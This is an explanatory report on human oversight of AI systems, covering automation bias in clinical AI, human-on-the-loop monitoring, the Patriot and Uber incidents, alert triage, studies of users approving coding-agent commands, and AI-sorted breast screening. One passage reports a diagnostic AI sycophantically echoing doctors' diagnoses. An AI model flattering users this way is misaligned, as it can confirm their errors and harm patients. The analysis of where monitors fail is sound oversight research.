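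These results have not always been replicated. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The doctors and students who classified heart sounds also did no better when they judged first. Forcing people to think should help only if they are likely to reach a better answer than the AI's wrong one, and both tasks are hard. When people estimate a risk of violence, they also have no source on the screen that can settle the question.

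Gentler designs may keep some of the benefit. *AI Watchdog* cites one study in which people were better at telling good claims from bad ones when an AI phrased its assessments as questions than when it gave causal explanations. In another, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of a solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the whole solution.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI analyses a case first. Seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first with ordinary resources such as medical references, then pasted their answers into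 the system and revised them after seeing the AI's response. The AI also compared the two analyses and criticised both.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI (the first answers of the AI-second group) | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the trial had enough cases to detect only a gap of about ten points. The AI-first group scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, and that difference was statistically significant. One study in Jackson's review also found better performance when the advice came first.

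Consulting the AI second took doctors about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure. The benefit of the extra time is unclear. On diagnosis and next steps, the AI-second doctors improved their score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, but the researchers did not plant errors or measure how often doctors accepted wrong advice. The AI was better than the unaided doctors on average, so the AI-first group could have scored higher simply by deferring to it more. A hospital concerned about rare, serious errors therefore cannot tell from these scores which order is safer.

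The trial did reveal a problem with giving the AI the doctor's answer along with the case, which is how most people would build a second opinion. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but it received both in the same message. In a sample of 29 cases from the AI-second group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen a doctor's answer, its list matched a full set of three in only 3% of cases. Everett and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) titled a follow-up *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. The AI may therefore confirm a doctor's mistake. The system can avoid this, without taking more of the doctor's time, by generating its analysis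 before it receives the doctor's answer and showing it afterwards.

Doctors who answer before seeing AI suggestions can still benefit from good advice. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), clinicians who received AI suggestions included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases, compared with 37.2% for those who did not. They rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. However, GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so they also rejected many correct suggestions.

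### Confidence signals

A confidence signal helps people decide which answers to check, though each check takes just as long. Suppose the assistant that is wrong in 5% of cases has a warning light that turns red for 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. In 1,000 cases, a doctor who checks only the red ones makes 135 two-minute checks and finds 40 of the 50 errors. That is about seven minutes per error, compared with 40 minutes if she checked every case. She misses the other ten errors because the green light gives her a reason not to check them.

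Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a light of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial of trained physicians in Pakistan. The trial's registration required participants to have had at least ten hours of instruction in using a language model. Seventy-two physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

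One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to set realistic expectations, and a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

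That result averages over sound and flawed recommendations, so it does not show whether the nudges also made physicians reject good advice. If the nudges made no difference in the three sound cases, physicians must have gained about 15 points in the three flawed ones. But a gain of 20 points in the flawed cases and a loss of five in the sound ones would give nearly the same average. In that second case, the nudges would lower the average score in any clinic where fewer than one in five recommendations was flawed.

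The light may also have worked better in the trial than it would in practice. Three other models can probably detect errors that researchers inserted more easily than mistakes they share with ChatGPT, and a shared mistake would get a green light. Because the same physicians received both the accuracy figure and the light, the trial cannot show which of the two helped.

Still, the light is one of the few measures that give the reviewer new information about whether a particular piece of advice is right, whether the problem is a hallucination or an unsupported recommendation. The doctor only has to glance at it, but the hospital has to pay to run three more models. It does little for omission errors, because in those cases there is no recommendation for it to rate.

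Jackson and colleagues describe a study that illustrates the danger of reassuring reviewers. Showing clinicians how certain an AI was improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI appeared highly certain. Warnings help only reviewers who can then work out what is wrong. In another study, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain, but did not help non-experts.

### Training

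Like forcing, training is aimed at automation bias, but it takes hours once instead of seconds or minutes in every case. There is little evidence that it works. In Qazi's first trial, flawed advice lowered the scores of trained physicians, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the training helped. In the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, and clinicians who knew more about AI performed no better with its help and, in one study, performed worse. Telling clinicians how well a system performed increased their trust, which helps only if they had trusted it too little.

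Medical schools are starting to teach students about the abilities and limits of AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that gave second-year medical students a lecture on the topic and practice with a chatbot. It notes that few studies have evaluated automation bias at this stage of training.

Practice with the tool itself might help doctors check its output more quickly, if it taught them which errors to expect and where in the record to look for them. A general lecture on AI does not speed up any particular check. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave all participants practice mazes with immediate feedback, because people in their pilot studies had behaved erratically until they knew the task and the AI. Clinicians seldom get similar practice, and none of the 45 studies in Jackson's review tested the effect of giving them feedback on their performance with the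 AI.

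## Human on the loop: a person monitors and can intervene

With a human on the loop, the system acts unless the person monitoring it steps in, whereas a system that needs approval waits until someone gives it. For example, if a doctor goes to lunch, orders she must sign wait until she returns, but orders she only monitors still go to the pharmacy.

Writers use "human on the loop" in different ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) applies it to weapons that select and attack targets while their operators can monitor and halt the attack. With a human in the loop, by contrast, the weapon attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. The European Commission's expert group on AI used a broader meaning in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which also covers intervention during the system's design. By that definition, an engineer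 who sets a maximum dose before launch is on the loop. This may be very useful, but it doesn't let anyone stop a wrong prescription that is already on its way.

A system's label can also differ from how it is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which the company has marketed as having an "operator on the loop". According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator must still decide whether the drone attacks, which puts the person in the loop. It is more worrying when people have less control than the label suggests. In 2012, Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited.

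Whether a person is in the loop or on it can depend on what happens when a timer runs out. Suppose each order waits ten minutes for a doctor's approval and then goes to the pharmacy anyway. Her screen has an "approve" button, but she is on the loop because orders can take effect without her. If unapproved orders expired after ten minutes instead, she would be in the loop. With the first kind of timer, her workload determines how many of the orders she can check. At two minutes per order, she can read 30 an hour. If 20 arrive in an hour, she can read them all, but if 100 arrive, 70 go out unread, and the pharmacy cannot tell which ones.

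### What monitoring needs in order to work

A person monitoring a system can prevent harm only if the problem shows up in something she is watching and she notices it. She then has to understand the problem and intervene before the harm happens, and the system's action has to be one she can stop or undo. She also needs a small enough caseload to reach the bad case in time. The table applies these conditions to three systems.

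| Condition | Outgoing prescriptions | Self-driving car | Coding agent deleting files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is visible | Often not: the list shows the dose but not the missing kidney test | Usually: the hazard is on the road | Yes, if the screen shows each command |
| The person notices | Hard in a long list of ordinary orders | Hard after hours without incident | Hard among hundreds of routine commands |
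| There is time to act | Usually hours | Seconds | Often less than a second |
| The action can be stopped or undone | Yes, until the patient takes the drug | Yes, until it is too late to brake | Only if there is a backup |
| The person is not watching too many cases | Depends on the hospital | One car | Often a few agents |

To meet the time condition, the person monitoring must notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm becomes unavoidable. If the order goes out at 10 a.m. and the woman takes her first tablet at 6 p.m., the doctor has eight hours. If the same assistant controlled a drip that was already running, the doctor might have a few minutes.

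Organisations often choose monitoring over approval because events move too fast for a person to approve each action, but that speed also makes it hardest for a monitor to intervene in time. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, for example, allowed supervised weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks that were urgent or came in overwhelming numbers. Someone who has no time to approve a shot may have no time to veto it either. Critics raised the same concern about software that selects targets at a hearing in Washington in September, warning that AI targeting may outpace human checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

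When an action is reversible, the monitor can repair a mistake afterward instead of having to stop it in time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by AI agents, programs that use tools to carry out tasks, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if such actions were spread randomly across tasks, a long task of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many tasks would have none and a few would have many.

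### Why people miss what they are watching for

Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour rests on laboratory work such as Norman Mackworth's in the 1940s. Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank dial in small steps, once a second. They had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

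Most of the decline came early, and people still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. The claim that people "cannot watch effectively" is therefore too strong for this task, although missing a quarter of errors would be alarming in a hospital. Reading a list of orders is more interesting than watching a blank dial, which may help a doctor stay alert. It is also harder, because a wrong dose is less distinctive than a double jump.

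A monitor can also miss errors because they are rare, even when she is not tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching simulated luggage images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff repeated the task with an option to correct the previous answer, and most of the difference disappeared. Many of the misses seem to have been hasty "no" responses that people recognised as wrong a moment later. This supports giving a monitor a short time to take back a decision, though that would not help her catch a wrong dose that looks ordinary however long she looks at it.

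People who are not doing a task themselves also lose track of what is going on, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested this by giving people decision problems with different amounts of automated help and then making the help fail. People who had relied on full automation had taken in the information about as well as the others, but they understood it less well and took longer to decide once they were on their own. So a person monitoring a system can be looking at the right screen and still need time to work out what is happening, which uses up some of the few seconds or minutes available to intervene.

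The crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009 is an extreme case. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recount in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that ice led to inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew put the plane into a stall. The crew apparently did not realise the plane was stalling, even though the computer was sounding stall warnings, because so many other alerts were competing for their attention. Stalls are rare in highly automated aircraft, so pilots get little practice in recognising them. Kahn and colleagues also point out that automation has made flying safer overall, so the crash does not show that pilots should fly by hand.

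### The Patriot missile incidents

The US Army's Patriot missile system shows how monitoring and approval can both turn into deference. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can run in several modes. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless an operator halts it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies threats and an operator must order the shot. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, on the grounds that operators have very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile.

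During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two, it misclassified allied aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and its missiles killed three airmen. In the third, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and that the plane had not answered the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

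The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It noted that the system had engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. An operator was therefore far more likely to see a friendly plane on the screen than an enemy missile, yet the system shot down only about one friendly plane per 20,000 missions. Errors that rare give operators very little experience of the system being wrong. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including displays, software and an operating philosophy that did not suit the mission.

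Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. A human was formally in the loop, so the incidents can't be explained as a failure of monitoring alone. Operators had learned to react fast and trust the system because of training built on drills, a default of automatic operation and the system's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Switching from monitoring to approval requires a person to confirm each shot, but it does little about the training, the default or the reputation.

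A culture of human control does not guarantee a better result either. The US Navy runs a very similar system, AEGIS, but involves more people in identifying each contact and stresses the equipment's faults in training. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military one. Intervention does harm when the system is right and the monitor is wrong, just as false rejections do when a person must approve the system's recommendations.

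### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat had the job of watching the road and taking over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of accidents but does not determine legal responsibility, published its report in 2019.

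The board reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg, then classifies her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | It determines that a collision is imminent, and holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounds an alert and starts to slow the car |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the steering wheel |

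The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour. At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs to spot a hazard when it is about three seconds away to stop in time. The alert gave the operator about 0.2 seconds, so it could not have helped even an attentive person. She could have prevented the crash only by watching the road herself, but she had been looking at her phone, which was playing a television programme. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact.

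Four of the conditions for monitoring therefore held: the hazard was visible, there was just enough time, the car had brakes and the operator had only one car to watch. The only condition that failed was that the operator notice the hazard. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against complacency. The company had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier. It could have reviewed recordings of its operators but rarely did.

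The one-second delay shows why an earlier alert was not an easy fix. Uber's engineers had added the delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. A system that warned the operator about every object it could not classify would have given her more than five seconds' notice of Herzberg, but presumably many false alarms as well.

Ordinary drivers have similar trouble. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while the driver is supposed to supervise. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote after a test in 2016 that he had driven past exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". Kahn and colleagues report that the US road safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. The regulator concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.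 In December 2023, Tesla responded by updating the software in two million cars to add more prominent alerts, and the regulator opened a new investigation the following April. These findings show that telling drivers to supervise does not ensure that they do, although they do not show how Autopilot compares with unaided driving.

### How many systems one person can supervise

The Uber operator had one car. Much of the economic appeal of monitoring, though, is that one person can supervise several systems at once. Robotics researchers, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, developed a measure called fan-out to estimate how many. It uses two quantities:

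- **Neglect time:** how long a system can run acceptably without attention.
- **Interaction time:** how long the person then needs to get it going properly again.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a system runs unattended for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the person can deal with four other systems while the first one runs, so the fan-out is 5. Doubling the neglect time to 16 minutes raises the fan-out to 9.

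The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the systems need attention one at a time. Real systems sometimes need it at the same time, so some must wait. Mary Cummings and colleagues, who studied operators of several drones, added this waiting time to the interaction time. If each system in the example also waits two minutes for attention, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3. Part of the wait comes from the person having to remember what each system was doing, which takes longer when there are more systems or they differ more.

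A bigger limitation for oversight is that fan-out measures how many systems a person can keep working, not how many she can keep safe. It assumes that she knows when a system needs her. This is obvious when an agent has stopped to ask a question, but not when it is confidently doing the wrong thing. Suppose she checks five systems in turn, for two minutes each, and a fault in one of them does irreversible damage after a minute. Even if she stops the fault as soon as she looks, she will look in time only 30% of the time. If the damage took ten minutes, she would always be in time, though sometimes with only two minutes to spare. Two teams with the same fan-out can therefore face very different risks, depending on how quickly faults cause damage.

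### Sorting through alerts

Organisations that cannot watch everything usually have software choose what the human monitor sees. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 50 (0.5%) are harmful. A detector that flags 80% of the harmful outputs and 5% of the harmless ones would raise 40 true alerts and about 498 false ones. Reviewing a day's 538 alerts at two minutes each would take about 18 hours.

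That is still far less than the 333 hours it would take to read all 10,000 outputs. But the reviewer sees roughly 12 false alarms for each real problem, and the detector misses ten harmful outputs, which she never sees. The next table shows the effect of changing one feature at a time.

| | Alerts | Share that are true | Harmful outputs not flagged | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 538 | 7% | 10 | 18 hours |
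| Flags 96% of harmful outputs | 546 | 9% | 2 | 18 hours |
| Flags 1% of harmless outputs | 140 | 29% | 10 | 5 hours |
| Original detector, 5% of outputs harmful | 875 | 46% | 100 | 29 hours |

Making the detector more sensitive catches eight more harmful outputs a day and adds almost no review time. Cutting its false alarms helps the reviewer most. The last row uses the same detector as the first, and its alerts are six times as likely to be right only because harmful outputs are ten times as common. A hospital that tests a detector on cases with many planted errors will therefore overestimate how reliable the alerts will be when its staff use it.

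The reviewer also misses some of the problems that the detector finds. If she recognises 60% of them, she stops 24 of the 50 harmful outputs, and 26 get through. She may do worse, since people tend to miss rare targets, and a reviewer who has just dismissed twelve alerts in a row has some reason to expect the next one to be false too.

Review time matters for the time condition too, because alerts queue. Suppose the hospital always has one reviewer on duty and alerts arrive at random, day and night. She is busy about 75% of the time, and by the standard queueing formula an alert waits three minutes on average before she opens it. If the system grows by a quarter, to 12,500 outputs a day, with the same reviewer and detector, she is busy 93% of the time and the average wait rises to 14 minutes. Harm that takes ten minutes to occur will then often occur before she opens the alert. Reviewing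 the most urgent alerts first would help if the software can identify them.

### From approving agents to watching them

The best current data on monitoring come from software development, where many people now supervise AI agents every day. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, writes and runs programs on the user's computer. For a long time it asked permission before each action by default, though users could let it act without asking.

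Users rely less on approvals as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns among newer users to around 9% among more experienced ones, where a turn is a stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's stopping. The company interprets this as a change from checking each step to stepping in when something needs redirecting. The Decoder was less generous in its report on the same study, writing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

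The data fit Anthropic's interpretation but do not establish that people monitor well. Someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise after a switch to automatic approval even if they paid no more attention. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted the harmful actions that users failed to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusual, and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

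Monitoring is also less common on complex tasks. Across Anthropic's other customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and could not see any review outside its systems, so the true figures may be higher.

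A later study suggests that users may lose little protection by giving up approval, because their approvals provided little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That rate alone proves little, because most requests are harmless. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

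The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like a vigilance decrement in realistic work, and a much steeper one than Mackworth's. Part of the drop may be because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest all along. The testers also had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, and people may be more careful on their own projects. Anthropic, which sells the product, had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Still, the miss rate is so high that approval would look like a strong safeguard only if these factors had a very large effect on the results.

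Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its single requests. Some users must have changed their minds rather than found an error in the plan, but the rejections show that people read plans and respond to them. The agent presents a plan once, before it starts work, and the plan concerns something the user understands and cares about.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic operation, rather than approval of each step, the default for individual and team subscribers, with software that blocks actions it classifies as risky. The study measured how well people approve commands, and there is no equivalent test of how well they monitor a running agent. The time condition gives some reason to doubt that they can do this reliably. A command that deletes a folder can finish before the user has read it, so a person watching the screen will mostly catch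 an agent heading in the wrong direction but seldom a single destructive step.

Longer runs make it tempting to supervise more agents. The median turn in the first study lasted about 45 seconds. A user who needs 30 seconds to read the result and reply has a fan-out of 2.5. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the duration of the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If an agent runs for 45 minutes and the user spends five minutes on the result, the fan-out is 10. But properly checking 45 minutes of an agent's work probably takes far longer than five minutes, so a user supervising ten agents would be keeping them busy without reviewing their work.

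### What monitoring can and cannot detect

Someone who monitors many cases can see patterns that are invisible in any one of them. Suppose the assistant advises the reduced dose of blood thinner for 20% of a hospital's patients, and a software update raises this to 30%. A doctor with ten such patients a week would see about three reduced doses instead of two, a difference too small to notice. The hospital, with 400 patients a week, would see about 120 instead of 80. Chance alone would rarely move the hospital's weekly figure by more than about 16, so an increase of 40 would be obvious. The example supports Schlicker and colleagues' suggestion that hospitals are better placed than individual doctors to notice a malfunction.

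Monitoring can also reveal repeated faults. A clinician who once saw Penda's model misread the shorthand "FGC" could correct the error and move on. If the model made the mistake regularly, someone monitoring it could search a month of its output for the wrong phrase, find every case, and have the fault fixed for everyone.

A count can show that something has changed but not whether the change is bad. The hospital may have admitted older patients that week, or the guideline may have changed, and someone has to open a sample of records to find out. A fault that has been there since the first day will not show up in the counts, because the faulty rate looks normal. By the time the weekly figure arrives, 400 patients have already had their prescriptions, so the warning mainly helps later patients unless the hospital can trace the affected orders and call people back.

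A single plausible fabrication barely changes such figures. If the assistant makes up one kidney test for one woman, the number of reduced doses goes from 80 to 81. Her order also looks normal on the doctor's list of outgoing orders. It shows a common drug at a common dose with a sensible reason, so it would not stand out however closely the doctor watched the list. Somebody has to look for the test in her record to find the error.

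## Mixed designs: selective review and AI that checks the human

Some designs fall between having a person approve every decision and having a person only monitor them. Under selective review, the system rates each case. Decisions it rates as safe take effect at once or get only a light check, and a person examines the rest. A hospital might send routine repeat prescriptions straight to the pharmacy but hold any order for a patient with poor kidney function until a doctor has read it. In the reverse arrangement, the clinician makes every decision and the AI interrupts only when it detects a likely error. Both designs save human effort and depend on how well the software picks the cases that need attention.

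### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the system's output in a particular case has a chance p of being wrong, and an error costs L. Leaving the case unreviewed then costs pL on average. A review costs r in the reviewer's time, and reviewed cases still end up wrong at a rate of q, which adds qL. Reviewing is cheaper when pL is greater than r + qL. Dividing by L gives the rule:

review a case when p > q + r/L

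If an error costs 100 times as much as a review (L = 100, r = 1) and 3% of reviewed cases still end up wrong, the threshold is 3% + 1% = 4%. The table applies this threshold to 1,000 cases, of which 900 have a 1% chance of error and 100 have a 20% chance.

| Policy | Reviews | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 29 | 2,900 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 30 | 4,000 |
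| Review only the 100 risky cases | 100 | 12 | 1,300 |

Reviewing every case costs the most because the reviewer raises the error rate in the safe cases from 1% to 3%. Even if reviews were free, the threshold for review would fall only to 3%, so a hospital that wants to review more cases profitably needs reviewers who make fewer mistakes.

A fixed q is a simplification, because more errors survive review when there were more to begin with. If a reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs, rejects 5% of correct ones and is wrong in 30% of the cases where they overrule the AI, the threshold is about 5.7%. The harm an error does also varies, so a dose of blood thinner should have a lower threshold than a reminder letter.

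### Confident mistakes and random audits

The rule depends on the true chance of error, but the hospital has only the system's estimate. Suppose the assistant rates orders that rest on an invented kidney test as 1% likely to be wrong, when 30% of them are wrong. Under the rule, the hospital reviews none of these orders, and their average cost is 30 each. Review would have reduced that to about 4.

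The hospital would also have trouble discovering this. Its reviewers see only the cases the system flagged as uncertain, so their records contain no information about the cases it rated safe. The remedy is for reviewers to check a random sample of the cases rated safe as thoroughly as the flagged ones.

The sample need not be large. If 4% of the cases rated safe were wrong, a sample of 75 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one error, so 75 clean results are good evidence that the true rate is lower. That assumes the auditor notices every error. An auditor who catches 60% of them would need about 125 cases. Auditors should also work from the patient's record without seeing the system's rating, since it might influence them.

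Small random samples often miss faults that affect few cases. If the assistant misreads the record for only one drug, and that drug makes up 1% of orders, a random sample of 75 orders has almost an even chance of including none for that drug. A hospital can partly make up for this by sampling extra cases from the groups where an error would do the most harm.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that selective review can work comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which compared AI-supported breast screening with the standard European practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those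 scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The lower-risk mammograms therefore got a lighter review rather than automatic clearance.

For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
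| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms.

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, so they include the cancers that screening missed. The trial's main test was whether AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI-supported design narrowly passed, because the upper limit of 18% was below the 20% margin. The news report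 *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) presents the 12% as an established reduction, but the difference could easily be chance.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have shown up at a later screening, but some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

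The trial also cannot separate the effect of the AI's sorting from the effect of its scores and marks, which drew radiologists' attention to suspicious images. The sorting clearly reduced the workload, but the scores and marks may have done more to help radiologists find the extra cancers.

### Why breast screening suited this design

Radiologists make the same decision about every mammogram, whether to recall the woman, so the developer could train and test the AI on more than 200,000 examinations. Biopsies and cancer registries later reveal most of the mistakes, so researchers can check how often a score of 3 or 10 corresponds to cancer. Cancer is also rare, at roughly 6 cases per 1,000 women, so most of the women rated as safe do not have cancer.

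The radiologist also has independent evidence, because they can examine the image whatever the score. People and AI also seem to miss somewhat different cancers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), at least one human first reader missed 15 of 95 cancers, and the AI missed 8. Seven of the AI's 8 misses were plain masses, compared with 7 of the 15 human misses. The human misses included more asymmetries and distortions. These numbers are too small to show how much the misses overlap in general.

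Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe two safeguards in the trial. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read mammograms alone. The team also decided in advance on a minimum detection rate of 3 cancers per 1,000 women and, after 80,000 women had enrolled, checked whether the trial met it. The results may not carry over to less experienced radiologists, or to other AI systems and X-ray machines.

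The assistant that advises on blood thinners has few of these advantages. It answers a different question for each patient, and no registry records whether the dose was right. Outcomes are not a reliable check either, because a patient can have a stroke on the correct dose or avoid one on the wrong dose. A hospital could still start with a narrow class of orders, such as repeat prescriptions for patients with a recent kidney test, and audit those before adding others.

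Even in screening, it is uncertain whether radiologists could leave the images with the lowest AI scores unread. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025) found that, in Norwegian data, the 70% of images with the lowest scores contained 1.8% of the cancers radiologists had detected. If the same held in MASAI, leaving that 70% unread would have saved at least 37,000 readings and missed about 6 cancers. By the cost rule, reading those images is worthwhile if finding one cancer is worth more than about 6,100 readings, ignoring false alarms.

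Radiologists may also have missed cancers in the low-scoring images. Other radiologists auditing those images might miss them too, so only follow-up of the women would reveal them. A software update can also change which cases count as safe. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. A hospital would need a new audit to detect this improvement.

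### The clinician decides and the AI interrupts

In the reverse arrangement, the clinician forms an independent judgement before the AI gives any advice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that used this design. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any image above a set AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The main risk is that clinicians take the lack of an AI alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

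The most detailed evidence on this design in everyday care comes from Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. The 2025 version of Penda's tool shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. In the 2025 study, Korom and colleagues found a drop in errors, mostly after Penda had worked to get clinicians to respond to the tool.

The tool also ran silently for the comparison group, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians with the tool were mostly not acting on it. After Penda made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they ranked against colleagues, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could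 be due to chance, and 13% afterwards.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and did not fall in the group without it. However, visits were longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

The study also provides a direct test of what a green light is worth, because independent physicians rated visits of every colour.

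| Tool's final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

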